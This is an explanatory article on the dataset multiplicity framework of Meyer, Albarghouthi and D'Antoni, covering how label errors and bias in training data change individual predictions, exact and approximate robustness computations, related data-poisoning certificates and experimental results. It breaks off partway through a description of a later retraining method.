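# The dataset multiplicity problem: Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni on predictions that depend on unreliable training data

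## What is dataset multiplicity, and how does it differ from predictive multiplicity?

Dataset multiplicity describes how errors and social bias in training data affect the predictions of a machine learning model. A training dataset records past cases, each with features, such as education or years of experience, and a label, the outcome that the model should learn to predict, such as a salary or "loan approved". If some records are wrong and nobody knows which, several versions of the dataset could be the accurate one. Dataset multiplicity exists when models trained on these plausible datasets make different predictions for some people, such as when one model approves an applicant's loan and another refuses it.

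The term comes from *The Dataset Multiplicity Problem* (2023), which Anna Meyer, Aws Albarghouthi and Loris D'Antoni published at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. All three were then at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. D'Antoni's background is in formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs rather than testing them on examples; it is the first topic listed on the university's expert page *Loris D'Antoni*. Albarghouthi also studies program verification, according to the university's page *Aws Albarghouthi*. D'Antoni moved to UC San Diego in 2024 after nine years at Wisconsin, according to UC San Diego's profile *"Great Department, Great People!"* (2025), and Meyer has taught at Carleton College since 2025, according to the college's page *Anna Meyer*.

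Drawing on ideas from verification, Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni sought to prove, for one particular person, that no error of a stated kind in the training data could change the prediction. They began with decision trees, models that sort cases through a series of yes-or-no tests. The method in their 2021 paper, *Certifying Robustness to Programmable Data Bias in Decision Trees*, lets an analyst specify a suspected error, for instance that up to 1% of the women in the data wrongly received a negative label. With 1,000 women in the dataset, more than 10²³ versions of the data are possible, far too many to train a model on each. In *Certifying Data-Bias Robustness in Linear Regression* (2022), they turned to linear regression and noted in passing that their work ran parallel to other researchers' studies of the many models that fit one dataset about equally well. Their 2023 paper develops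 that parallel and introduces the term "dataset multiplicity".

### From one dataset to a set of datasets

The definitions start from a training algorithm A, which takes a dataset D and returns a model f = A(D). Given the features x of a new person, called the test case, the model returns a prediction f(x). Meyer and colleagues require A to be deterministic, so the same data always produce the same model. They also let A stand for the whole procedure, including cleaning the data and tuning the model's settings. With this procedure fixed, the prediction for a given person can change only if the data change.

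The analyst then specifies the multiplicity model, written M(D), which despite its name is a set of datasets and not a trained model. It holds every plausible dataset that the analyst admits, given what is known about the errors in D. Training on each member in turn would produce a set of models:

A(M(D)) = { f : f = A(D′) for some D′ in M(D) }

A prediction for x is ε-robust if no model in this set moves it by more than ε. In symbols, every D′ in M(D) must satisfy

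A(D)(x) − ε ≤ A(D′)(x) ≤ A(D)(x) + ε.

A yes-or-no prediction needs no margin and is robust if every plausible dataset leads to the same answer.

The definition applies to one person at a time. It is also a worst-case definition, since a single dataset in M(D) that leads to a different prediction is enough to make the original prediction non-robust, however unlikely that dataset is. The paper loosely calls the resulting range of predictions a "confidence interval", but M(D) assigns no probabilities to its datasets, so the range doesn't show how likely any value in it is.

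The paper's main example is a company that trains a model on its current employees' salaries to set the pay of new ones. The company knows that women earn less than men on average and that discrimination explains part of the gap, but it cannot tell which individual salaries discrimination has lowered. Trained on the recorded salaries, the model predicts a salary of $73,000 for one new employee. If each woman's recorded salary may be too low by up to $10,000, M(D) contains every dataset that leaves the features and the men's salaries unchanged and raises each woman's salary by between $0 and $10,000. In the paper's figure, changing only two labels raises the prediction to about $78,000, and predictions from the models trained on all the datasets in M(D) range from $68,000 to $83,000.

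The offer can fall even when salaries in the data only rise, because a linear model fits one straight line through all the employees. If pay goes up among people with little experience, the left end of the line lifts and the line becomes flatter, which can lower the prediction for someone with a lot of experience.

With ε set at $10,000, the permitted band around $73,000 runs from $63,000 to $83,000. The whole range fits inside, if only just, so the prediction is robust. With ε at $5,000 the band stops at $78,000 and the prediction is not robust. (A worked example later in the paper gives the original offer as $78,000, apparently borrowing the figure from the altered dataset. Both verdicts come out the same.)

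A robust prediction can still be wrong. If the company's features are only weakly related to what a person's work is worth, every plausible dataset may lead to the same bad offer. The company learns only whether this offer depends on the data errors it suspects.

### Which datasets count as plausible

The definition puts no limit on what M(D) may contain, so it can cover problems other than wrong labels. If a scale can be off by 5 grams, M(D) contains every dataset whose weights are each within 5 grams of those recorded in D. If a survey missed up to 20 members of a minority, M(D) contains D and every dataset formed by adding at most 20 people from that group, with any features and labels they could have had.

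People also misreport facts about themselves. Meyer and colleagues use the example of height on dating profiles, where men add half an inch on average and women about a sixth of an inch, with considerable variation. M(D) then lets each height vary within an interval that depends on gender. The interval printed for men, from 1.26 inches below the reported height to 2.26 inches above it, has its signs reversed, since men are mostly shorter than they report. This mistake doesn't undermine the idea, but it shows how easily a false belief about the errors in the data could enter M(D) and affect every verdict based on it.

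These doubts can be combined. In 2021, Meyer and colleagues built a language for decision trees that could express in one specification both that some women had wrongly received poor evaluations and that some Black men's records were missing.

Someone has to choose which datasets go into the set, and the data alone cannot determine that choice. The salary example assumes that women are underpaid. An analyst could describe the same pay gap by assuming that men are overpaid, in which case M(D) would contain datasets where the women's salaries are unchanged and each man's is lower by up to $10,000. Suppose a company has two employees in the same job, a woman earning $60,000 and a man earning $70,000, and an algorithm offers newcomers the average, $65,000. If the woman may be underpaid by up to $10,000, the offer could be anything from $65,000 to $70,000. If the man may be overpaid by up to $10,000,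 it could be anything from $60,000 to $65,000. Both sets include a dataset with equal pay, at $70,000 in the first and $60,000 in the second, but the two ranges of offers share only the original $65,000.

Meyer and colleagues hold that there is no single right M(D), that "any judgment will be normative", and that data scientists should choose it together with people who know the field. Their experiments with real data confirm that the framing also matters outside toy cases.

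The size of the set is also a judgement. Enlarging M(D) can only remove robust predictions, because a prediction is robust only if every dataset in the set leads to it. Robustness covers only the errors the analyst considered, so an analyst who admits few doubts about the data will find many predictions robust. In the 2022 version of the salary example, Meyer and colleagues supposed that women might be underpaid by up to $2,000, a fifth of the later figure. Both figures are illustrations, and a company using the method would have to justify its own.

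### Predictive multiplicity: one dataset, many good models

Researchers had noticed well before 2023 that a prediction can depend on something other than the facts of a person's case. In 2001, the statistician Leo Breiman pointed out that many models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. He worried about explanation, because it is unclear which of several well-fitting models describes the world. Concern about conflicting decisions for individuals came later, when *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) formally defined the problem.

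They begin with the most accurate model of a given type, for instance the best linear classifier, and collect every model of that type whose error rate on the training data is within a chosen margin of the best one. This is the set of good models, also known as the Rashomon set. Predictive multiplicity exists if some model in the set disagrees with the best one about at least one person in the training data. (Marx and colleagues also write ε for their margin, but theirs is a difference in error rate, whereas the ε of dataset multiplicity is a change in one prediction.)

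Their smallest example has 100 people and two yes-or-no features, which divide the people into four groups of 25. People with exactly one of the two features have a positive label, and those with both or neither have a negative one. No linear classifier can get all four groups right. Four different classifiers each get three groups right and a different one wrong, so all four are 75% accurate. Any two of them give different predictions for 50 people, and no one gets the same prediction from all four.

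Two measures follow from this. Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction changes under at least one good model, which is 100% in this example. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that could change if one good model replaced the best one, which is 50% here. Marx and colleagues computed both for a well-known dataset on reoffending, which the news organisation ProPublica assembled to examine COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk. Discrepancy was more than 17%, reached by a model only 1% less accurate than the best one, and ambiguity was 44%.

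Accuracy limits discrepancy, because two yes-or-no models can disagree about a person only if one of them is wrong about that person. The share of disagreements therefore cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. In the example of the four groups, each classifier has an error rate of 25%, and they disagree on 50% of people, the most possible. This limit does not apply to dataset multiplicity. A model trained on a different plausible dataset need not be accurate on the recorded one, because the recorded labels may be wrong. Even when a model fits the recorded dataset D perfectly, changing a few labels can lead to a different model.

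Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), in *Model Multiplicity*, define predictive multiplicity more broadly, as occurring when models of equivalent accuracy predict different classes for some people in the training or test data. They worry about how a lender could justify refusing someone whom an equally accurate model would accept. They count almost every decision in building a model as a possible source, including the choice of training records, so their account already lets the data vary to some extent. The contrast is clearer with Marx and colleagues, who keep the data fixed and vary the model, while Meyer and colleagues keep the training algorithm fixed and vary the data. The criteria for including alternatives also differ, since a rival model must be accurate on the recorded data, whereas a rival dataset must be a believable account of what the data should have been.

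Neither kind of multiplicity implies the other. For example, suppose a lender has 100 past applicants and two rules to choose from: approve people with a steady job, or approve people who own a home. The training algorithm picks the rule that matches more of the recorded labels. The job rule matches 90 and the home rule 87. The rules give different answers for the 17 applicants who have a steady job or a home but not both. The job rule is right about 10 of them and the home rule is right about the other 7.

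Suppose the lender counts any rule within five percentage points of the best as good, and believes that at most one label is wrong. Both rules are then good, so there is predictive multiplicity. But there is no dataset multiplicity, because the algorithm picks the job rule whichever label is wrong. Correcting one label can at most take a match from the job rule and give it to the home rule, which leaves the job rule ahead by 89 matches to 88.

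Now suppose the margin is only two points and up to two labels may be wrong. Because the home rule is three points behind, it is no longer good enough, and predictive multiplicity disappears. But correcting two labels can turn 90 to 87 into 88 to 89. The algorithm then picks the home rule on that plausible dataset, and an applicant with a job and no home is refused instead of approved.

### Varying the data and the model together

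Since the two are independent, a researcher who studies only one can miss the other. Ganesh, Hsu and Farnadi (2026) argue in *Data as a Lever* that looking at either in isolation gives "only an incomplete picture".

The lender example supports their argument, even with the strict two-point margin and at most one wrong label. The home rule is three points behind on the recorded data, so an analyst looking for predictive multiplicity finds none. An analyst looking for dataset multiplicity also finds none, because the algorithm picks the job rule on every plausible dataset. But on some of those datasets the job rule leads by only 89 to 88, which puts the home rule within the margin. A lender whose accurate records matched one of these datasets could justifiably have chosen the home rule and refused the applicant with a job and no home. Finding this possibility requires varying both the labels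 and the rule.

Ganesh and colleagues ask how a developer's handling of the data changes the amount of predictive multiplicity, though they do not compute such a combined set. They compare neighbouring datasets, which are versions of equal size that differ in a small number of records. One of their cases is imputation, the filling in of missing values, which many developers treat as routine cleaning. They took American census survey data for predicting income, deleted some of the training values at random and filled the gaps in different ways. For each version they trained 100 models, kept the good ones and measured ambiguity on separate test data. Ambiguity, the share of people whose prediction depended on the choice of model, ranged from 14% to 24% depending on how they filled the gaps.

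Ganesh and colleagues obtained those two figures with methods they designed to lower or raise multiplicity, so the figures show how far a developer could push the result. For each missing value, the methods look at what five standard techniques would fill in and choose the candidate that leaves a model least confident, to lower multiplicity, or most confident, to raise it. It is surprising that uncertainty lowers multiplicity, but this follows from how they define a good model. They set the same limit on loss, a measure of a model's error, for every version of the data. Ambiguous values make the data harder to fit, so fewer models stay under the limit and there is less room for disagreement. Earlier studies, which compared different prediction tasks and set the limit separately for each, found more multiplicity where the data were harder to fit. The shift from 14% to 24% is therefore good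 evidence that data handling matters, but its direction depends on the convention used to define a good model.

Chance in data collection has a similar effect. *Observational Multiplicity* (2025) points out that even a developer with a fully deterministic procedure starts from a sample that could have come out differently, and it calls the resulting disagreement among models "observational multiplicity". *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) measures how much this matters in an experiment with synthetic data. In the experiment, 10,000 models were trained on a single sample of 8,000 records, and another 10,000 were each trained on a fresh sample of the same size. Using only the single sample significantly underestimated predictive multiplicity, both for individuals and for the dataset as a whole.

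That paper also uses the term "dataset multiplicity", but for variation among samples drawn from the same source. Training models on fresh samples shows how much their predictions depend on chance in the sampling. If an employer has underpaid women for decades, every new sample of its payroll will contain the same underpayment, and models trained on those samples may agree closely while all repeating it. The M(D) of Meyer and colleagues can include datasets that further sampling would never produce, such as the payroll as it would be if the employer had paid women fairly.

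## How can the range of possible predictions be computed?

Training a model on every dataset in M(D) is impossible even when the doubts about the data are small. One dataset that Meyer and colleagues use covers 26,153 people in Wisconsin, with a label for whether each earned more than $50,000. If up to 1% of those labels may be wrong, there are more than 10⁶⁰⁰ plausible datasets. If the labels are salaries that may be too low by any amount up to $10,000, there are infinitely many. Training on a random selection of these datasets can't prove that a prediction is robust, because robustness depends on the worst case, which the selection could miss.

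For linear regression fitted by least squares, a common kind of model, Meyer and colleagues can skip the search and calculate the highest and lowest possible predictions directly, provided that only the labels are in doubt.

### The prediction as a weighted sum of labels

A linear model multiplies each feature by a coefficient and adds up the results. Let X be the table of features, with one row for each of the n training examples, y the list of their n labels, and θ the list of coefficients. Least squares chooses the θ that makes the sum of the squared differences between predictions and labels as small as possible. A formula gives the answer in one step:

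θ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy

The prediction for a new person with features x is θᵀx. Substituting the formula for θ and regrouping the terms gives

ŷ = z·y, where z = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ.

The prediction is therefore a weighted sum of the training labels. The list z holds one weight for each training example. It depends only on the features, so it stays the same whichever labels are wrong. If label i rises by one, the prediction changes by zᵢ. If several labels change, their effects add up.

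Some weights can be negative, which is why higher salaries in the data can lower an offer.

The same formula works for yes-or-no decisions, with −1 and +1 as the labels. The prediction is yes if ŷ is above zero. A prediction is robust if no plausible dataset moves ŷ across zero.

### Finding the highest and lowest predictions

The analyst describes the possible label errors with three parameters. The number k is the most labels that may be wrong. Δ gives an interval for how far each label's true value may lie below or above the recorded one. The condition φ specifies which data points may have wrong labels. In the salary example, φ selects women, Δ is the interval from $0 to $10,000, and k equals n, because any number of the women may be underpaid. For a spam filter whose developers estimate that up to 2% of emails have the wrong label, k is 2% of n, φ includes every email, and Δ allows each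 label to switch between −1 and +1.

The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Compute the weights z for the person in question.
2. Score each label by the most that changing it could raise the prediction. If its weight is positive, that means moving the label to the top of its interval, and if the weight is negative, to the bottom. A label that φ excludes scores zero.
3. Change the k labels with the highest scores. The new value of z·y is the highest possible prediction.
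4. Return to the recorded labels and repeat the process for reductions, which gives the lowest possible prediction.

The range is exact because the effects of changing different labels add up. Moving a label part of the way through its interval never shifts the prediction further than moving it to the better end, and replacing one of the top k labels with a lower-scoring one never increases the total shift. No plausible dataset can therefore give a prediction outside the range. The datasets with the labels altered in steps 3 and 4 are plausible, and they give the predictions at the two ends of the range. If a prediction is not robust, the analyst gets a list of label changes that would alter it, and could check those records first.

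This shortcut would fail for a decision tree, because changing one label can alter the question at the top of the tree. Labels that previously had no influence on a person's prediction may then determine it.

### A worked example with six training points

Suppose there are six training points with a single feature t, at −5, −3, −1, 1, 3 and 5. The three with negative t have the label −1 and the three with positive t have the label +1. The model has an intercept, a constant added to every prediction. For a new case at t = 5, the formula gives these weights:

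| Training point | Recorded label | Weight | Change in prediction if the label switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | −1 | −0.190 | −0.381 |
| −3 | −1 | −0.048 | −0.095 |
| −1 | −1 | 0.095 | +0.190 |
| 1 | +1 | 0.238 | −0.476 |
| 3 | +1 | 0.381 | −0.762 |
| 5 | +1 | 0.524 | −1.048 |

With the recorded labels, the prediction is 1.286, so the answer is yes. If one label may be wrong, switching the label at 5 lowers the prediction most, to 0.238. The answer is still yes, so the prediction is robust to one error. If two labels may be wrong, also switching the label at 3 lowers the prediction to −0.524 and changes the answer to no. Only switching the label at −1 can raise the prediction, to 1.476. The exact range for two errors is therefore −0.524 to 1.476.

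A new case at t = 1 lies closer to the boundary, with a prediction of 0.257. If any one of the three positive labels is wrong, the answer changes.

The condition φ can matter as much as k. If only the points with negative t could have wrong labels, the lowest possible prediction at t = 5 would be 0.810, even if all three labels were in doubt.

### Ridge regression and the cost of the exact method

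In practice Meyer and colleagues use ridge regression, a variant of least squares that penalises large coefficients to make the model more stable. Its standard formula is θ = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy, where I is the identity matrix and λ sets the penalty's strength. The prediction is still a weighted sum of the labels, so the same algorithm works.

Meyer and colleagues print −λI instead of +λI in both the preprint and the published paper, which looks like a misprint. With a minus sign, the matrix in the six-point example would have no inverse when λ is 6. They also report that a larger λ makes predictions more robust, which fits a penalty on large coefficients.

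A more substantial limitation is that λ must stay fixed. The computed range is exact for a model whose λ was chosen in advance. If a developer would instead have tuned λ on each plausible dataset, as the general definition allows, the weights z would depend on the labels, and the range could miss some predictions.

Meyer and colleagues compared their algorithm with a general-purpose solver for mixed-integer linear programs, which are optimisation problems where some quantities must be whole numbers. On a laptop, the solver took 498.8 seconds to check 100 people from the Income dataset, which includes the Wisconsin records, and their algorithm took 2.5 seconds. On a dataset of mortgage applications the times were 616.6 and 7.5 seconds. The appendix calls the solver "over 80% slower", but these figures make it about 200 and 80 times slower. (The two runs didn't do quite the same work: the solver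 always allowed 10% of the labels to change, whereas the algorithm stopped once a prediction changed.)

### A faster method that can only prove robustness

The exact method must be rerun for each person, because the weights z depend on that person's features. Meyer and colleagues also offer an approximate method that does most of the computation only once. Each coefficient of the model is also a weighted sum of the labels, so the same algorithm can find its lowest and highest possible values. Together these intervals form a box that contains every model in A(M(D)). To check a person's prediction, the analyst combines the intervals with that person's features, which takes very little time.

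The box also contains models that no plausible dataset could produce. In the six-point example with two wrong labels, the intercept can fall as low as −0.667 and the slope as low as −0.029. Together they give a lower bound of −0.810 at t = 5, well below the exact bound of −0.524. No pair of errors produces both minimums, because the lowest intercept requires switching two positive labels and the lowest slope requires switching the labels of the points at 5 and −5.

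The method can therefore prove that a prediction is robust, but not that it isn't. If the box rules out any change larger than the permitted margin, the prediction is robust. If the box allows a larger change, the prediction may still be robust. Suppose the analyst wants to know whether two errors could move the prediction at t = 5 by more than 2. The exact method shows that they can move it by at most 1.81, so the prediction is robust. The box allows a change of 2.10, so it can't be used to prove this.

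Meyer and colleagues prove that no smaller box of this kind would contain all the possible models. The box can still include impossible models because it treats the coefficients separately. In effect, each coefficient gets its own k wrong labels, so the overestimate can grow with the number of features.

The loss was severe in their experiments. On the Income data and on a set of handwritten 1s and 7s, with 2% of labels possibly wrong, the exact method found about 80% of predictions robust, while the box proved none of them robust. The exact method's figure is higher here than in their main results because they chose λ to favour robustness, which slightly reduced accuracy. With 1% of labels possibly wrong, the box proved robustness for 90% of the digits and over 60% of the Income cases.

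In return, the box took 30.7 seconds to check 10,000 Income cases, while the exact method took 383.5 seconds. For 100 cases the box was slower, at 4.4 seconds against 2.5, because building it takes time however few people the analyst checks. Saving about six minutes on 10,000 cases hardly justifies losing so many proofs. The box makes more sense for a service that expects few errors and has to check very large numbers of people or check each one immediately.

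### Certificates against data poisoning

A certificate is a proof that a particular prediction is robust. Much of the research on certificates concerns data poisoning, in which an attacker alters training data to change a model's predictions. Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, give the example of a loan applicant who corrupts the training labels so that the model approves the loan. The same certificates cover accidental errors, because if no change to k labels can alter a prediction, it makes no difference whether an attacker or a careless clerk changed them.

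*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) defines two properties by which researchers judge certificates. A method is sound if every prediction it certifies as robust is robust, and complete if it certifies every robust prediction. The exact method for least squares is both sound and complete, while the box method is only sound.

Many defences get their proofs by changing the model. Rosenfeld and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, had already used the fact that least squares is linear in the labels. They train classifiers on randomly altered labels and combine the results, so that a few deliberate changes have little effect among the random ones. The certificate applies to this combined classifier. Meyer and colleagues' method suits their purpose better because it leaves the original model as it is and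 can restrict the label errors it considers to one group of people. A lender checking whether it can rely on a decision needs a certificate for the model that made it.

Another defence, by Levine and Feizi (2021), splits the training data into many parts, trains a separate model on each and takes a majority vote. A wrong label affects only one part, so it can change at most one vote. If 1,000 models vote 700 to 300, 199 wrong labels cannot overturn the result. The method works with any type of model, including neural networks. Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* that on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 training images, a vote among 1,000 models was provably correct for half of the test images even with 392 wrong labels.

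Splitting the data works badly when labels are scarce. Gosch and colleagues describe a dataset with seven categories where a split into 281 parts leaves each model an average of four labels to learn from. They compensate by letting the models generate extra labels.

The voting certificate is also pessimistic, because it assumes that one wrong label always changes a model's vote. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) calculated how many wrong labels each model could tolerate. Using these numbers, they showed that a vote among only 10 models on CIFAR-10 tolerated up to 26.5% more wrong labels for the median image than the standard certificate gave for 1,000 models. They also found that a single model trained on all the data often had stronger guarantees than a vote among models of the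 same type.

### Beyond least squares

The exact method is so fast more because it uses least squares than because linear models are simple. Gupta and colleagues studied linear classifiers without assuming a particular training procedure. They proved that finding the smallest number of recorded labels a linear classifier must contradict to change its answer on a chosen test case is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows an algorithm that solves every case efficiently. They therefore calculate upper and lower bounds on that number. In one dataset of handwritten digits, they found that changing two labels out of thousands was enough for a linear classifier to read a particular 0 as a 4.

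Errors in the features, unlike errors in the labels, change the weights z, because the features appear in the matrix that the formula inverts. Zhu, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Uncertain Data*, extended the approach of Meyer and colleagues to linear regression with errors in both features and labels. They enclose the possible models in a zonotope, a shape that can represent dependence between coefficients. In the six-point example, an error at t = 5 lowers the intercept and the slope together. A zonotope can capture this, whereas a box treats the two as independent. The method is sound but not complete. Zhu and colleagues present it as an improvement on the interval arithmetic of Meyer and colleagues. That is a fair comparison with the box, but it leaves out the exact method for label errors.

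For decision trees, the 2021 method of Meyer and colleagues is likewise sound but not complete. They said in 2023 that an exact solution was still impractical even for these simple models.

Most neural networks learn by gradient descent, which adjusts the model's parameters in many small steps. In *Abstract Gradient Training*, Sosnin and colleagues calculate, at each step, bounds on the parameters that training could have reached with any permitted version of the data. Their method works for many kinds of model and leaves the training procedure unchanged, but the bounds tend to widen as training continues. Mohgaonkar and colleagues report that the bounds can become useless within a few steps, especially when there are more than two classes.

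Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) removed this looseness in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* by writing the possible data errors, every training step and the final predictions into one optimisation problem. The answers are exact for a given starting point and order of the data, but the method takes a great deal of computing. They tested it only on models with a single linear layer. With 100 training points and an hour of computing, they could establish the worst total error over 40 test cases for at most five wrong labels. This is harder than checking one prediction, but the contrast with least squares is still large.

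Exact results for neural networks have come from treating their layers as infinitely wide, which makes training a network equivalent to training a simpler model that compares each new case with the training examples. Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, used this equivalence to give the first exact certificate for neural networks against wrong labels. They turned the question into a mixed-integer linear program, the approach that Meyer and colleagues had found too slow for their own problem. According to Mohgaonkar and colleagues, it is practical only for datasets of up to a few hundred examples.

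Mohgaonkar and colleagues then made the calculation much faster. They showed that if training penalises errors weakly enough, the prediction depends on the sign of a weighted sum of the labels, with weights that, as in least squares, don't depend on the labels. The worst case therefore again comes from changing the labels with the largest effects first. On CIFAR-10, they could prove some test predictions correct even with 1,000 wrong labels, or 2% of the training set.

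For CIFAR-10, the infinitely wide network was itself a linear model because it had no non-linear step. It was trained on features that a separate network had extracted from the images without using any labels. Meyer and colleagues had suggested in 2023 that their own method could similarly be extended to neural networks by treating all but the last layer as a fixed source of features. For networks of finite width, the certificates of Mohgaonkar and colleagues hold only approximately, and the approximation improves as the network gets wider.

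## How many predictions depend on a few training labels?

Meyer and colleagues used their exact method to measure the robustness rate, the share of test cases whose predictions are robust, on three yes-or-no tasks. On the Income data, the model predicts whether a person in Wisconsin earned more than $50,000. On the Loan Application Register (LAR), a public record of US mortgage applications, it predicts whether the lender approved the loan. On part of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, it distinguishes 1s from 7s. For Income and LAR, they trained on 80% of the data, tested on 10% and averaged the results over ten splits.

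In the table below, any label may be wrong, up to the percentage at the top of each column.

| Task | Accuracy | 0.25% wrong | 1% wrong | 2% wrong | 5% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 76.5% | 81.4% | 50.7% | 23.3% | 1.7% |
| Mortgages (LAR) | 61.9% | 88.1% | 61.3% | 33.7% | 0.4% |
| Digits (MNIST) | 98.9% | 96.3% | 84.4% | 60.8% | 13.1% |

If 1% of labels may be wrong, errors could change 49.3% of the Income predictions and 38.7% of the mortgage predictions. For the digits, 1% is about 130 labels. In their 2022 preprint, Meyer and colleagues also tested the COMPAS data on reoffending, where 1% is about 49 labels, and found that 72.8% of predictions were robust.

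Accuracy is a poor guide to robustness. The mortgage model is much less accurate than the income model, but more of its predictions are robust to 1% of the labels being wrong. A robustness rate of 100% isn't the goal, because a model whose predictions never changed with its training labels would have learned nothing from them.

Other kinds of model can be just as fragile. Yang, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, studied logistic regression, which has no one-step formula as least squares does. They estimated each label's influence on a prediction, switched the most influential labels until the estimated prediction crossed the decision boundary, and retrained the model to check. Across five tasks, including loan defaults and hate speech, between 39% and 87% of predictions changed after retraining, often with fewer than 2% of the labels switched.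 The other predictions may also be fragile, because a method based on estimates can miss a set of labels that would change them.

Yang and colleagues also found that changing a few labels could overturn some of the model's very confident predictions. When they corrupted up to 30% of the labels in advance, the model's accuracy barely fell, but overturning a prediction took fewer additional label changes. A developer who watches only accuracy or confidence could miss how easily a prediction can be overturned.

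### Exact incomes, and the trade-off with accuracy

Meyer and colleagues also predicted each person's exact income and counted a prediction as robust if errors in the recorded incomes could not move it by more than $2,000. If 1% of the recorded incomes may be off by up to $10,000 in either direction, 69.6% of predictions are robust. The rate drops to 3.6% if 2% of incomes may be off, and to zero at 3%.

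The drop is steeper than in the yes-or-no tasks, probably because everyone's prediction has the same margin. In a yes-or-no task, predictions for people far from the boundary can withstand many more label errors than predictions for people close to it.

The rates in the table come from models tuned for accuracy. With 2% of labels possibly wrong, a heavier ridge penalty raises the robustness rate on Income from 23.3% to about 80% and lowers accuracy by at most two percentage points. A low robustness rate can therefore reflect how the developer tuned the model as well as how unreliable the data are.

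### When only one group's labels may be wrong

These tests allowed errors anywhere, but an analyst may know more about where errors occur. Meyer and colleagues therefore repeated the tests with targeted errors, which occur only in one group and only in one direction. In one version, only the negative labels of Black people or women could be wrong, as if discrimination had lowered their incomes or kept them from getting loans. In the other, only the positive labels of White people or men could be wrong, as if employers and lenders had favoured them.

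If up to 12% of the labels in the Income dataset may be wrong, no prediction is robust when the errors can be anywhere. Over 60% of predictions are robust if only White people's positive labels may be wrong, and over 95% are if only Black people's negative labels may be wrong. So an analyst who describes the racial income gap as underpayment of Black people would find far more robust predictions than one who describes it as overpayment of White people.

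Much of this difference comes from the size of the groups. The paper reports that Black people make up 2.6% of the Wisconsin data and fewer than 2% of the Income data. Allowing errors in 12% of the Wisconsin labels permits about 3,100 errors, but the dataset includes only about 680 Black people, some of whom already have a positive label, so errors limited to this group would fall far short of that number.

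But unrestricted errors in 1% of labels leave only half of the Wisconsin predictions robust, so size cannot be the whole explanation. Targeting also rules out many of the labels that would most influence a given person's prediction, and it allows changes in only one direction.

For mortgages, targeting raised the overall robustness rate by up to 30 percentage points.

Robustness rates also differed between demographic groups in Meyer and colleagues' income models for Georgia, Louisiana, Maryland, Oregon and Wisconsin. With errors allowed anywhere, men's predictions were more robust than women's in every state except Wisconsin, sometimes by more than 20 percentage points. Black people had higher rates than White people in Georgia and Louisiana, but White people had far higher rates in Oregon.

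Meyer and colleagues suspect that the gap in Oregon is so large because only 1.4% of the people in its data are Black, compared with almost a quarter in Georgia, Louisiana and Maryland. Five states are too few to test this. A group's rate also depends on how many of its members have predictions close to the boundary, which may be unrelated to the group's size.

Targeted errors can widen the gaps between groups. When only Black people's negative labels could be wrong, robustness rose modestly for Black people and far more for White people. The other targeted versions also produced larger gains for the group whose labels stayed fixed. This makes sense because race and gender are among the features, and people with similar features tend to have more influence on each other's predictions. The 2022 preprint suggests that group size matters too. When Meyer and colleagues limited errors to Black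 people's labels, robustness rose clearly for both groups in Georgia, but in Wisconsin it rose almost only for White people.

Meyer and colleagues ask readers to treat the targeted results as "toy phenomena". They reduced race and gender to two categories each and relied on "folk wisdom" about bias because they are not social scientists. Real discrimination is also more complicated than one-way errors in a single group. The experiments are good evidence that the choice of M(D) affects the results, but readers can learn little from them about actual pay or lending in these states.

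### Worst-case errors and likely errors

For each person, the algorithm searches the 26,153 Wisconsin labels for the roughly 262 (1%) whose errors would do most to change that person's income prediction. It repeats the search for the next person and may choose a completely different 262. No single dataset has to contain all these errors, so the table does not show that half of the predictions would change if 1% of the labels were wrong.

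The paper does not report how many predictions one plausible dataset could change at once. It could be far fewer than all the plausible datasets together could change. Similarly, in the COMPAS results of Marx and colleagues, no single good model changed nearly as many predictions as all the good models together.

The six-point example shows the difference between possible and likely changes. The prediction at t = 5 is yes, and two wrong labels can change it to no. Only three of the 15 possible pairs of labels change the answer, and each combines the label at 5 with the one at 3, 1 or −5. If exactly two labels are wrong and every pair is equally likely, the chance of a different answer is 20%. If each label instead has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the chance is about 3%.

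The difference grows in large datasets, because worst-case errors all push a prediction the same way, while random errors partly cancel out. Suppose every label's weight in one person's prediction is either w or −w. Switching the 262 worst labels moves the prediction by 524w. Switching 262 labels at random typically moves it by about 32w, roughly a sixteenth as far, because the sum of k random changes typically grows only with the square root of k.

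On average, random errors also move a prediction slightly towards zero. If each label has a 1% chance of being wrong, the average prediction over all the possible datasets is 98% of the original, which still gives the same answer.

Meyer and colleagues conclude that non-robust predictions may be "artifacts of the random nature of data collection". Some may be, but a worst-case test can't measure how many, because random errors would leave many of these predictions unchanged.

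The worst case is the right standard if someone might tamper with the labels. It can also be more realistic when errors are systematic. If a lender wrongly refused many similar applicants for the same reason, those errors push predictions for people like them in the same direction and don't cancel out.

Meyer and colleagues call a probabilistic version of their framework the most important technical direction for future work, and expect it to be more fruitful than finding exact solutions for more complicated models. They suggest asking what proportion of reasonable datasets would change a given prediction. The answer depends on how likely each dataset is, as the 20% and 3% for the same prediction at t = 5 show. An analyst would therefore have to choose probabilities as well as M(D).

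### Estimating likelihoods by retraining

Nagaraj, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Regretful Decisions under Label Noise*, estimate such likelihoods. They cite the 2023 paper only in passing, as one of several works on multiplicity. Their method needs a noise model, which gives the probability that a label is wrong. This probability can be the same for everyone, or it can depend on the true outcome, the person's group or other features. The method has four steps:

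1. Use the noise model and the frequency of each outcome to calculate the chance that each recorded label is wrong.
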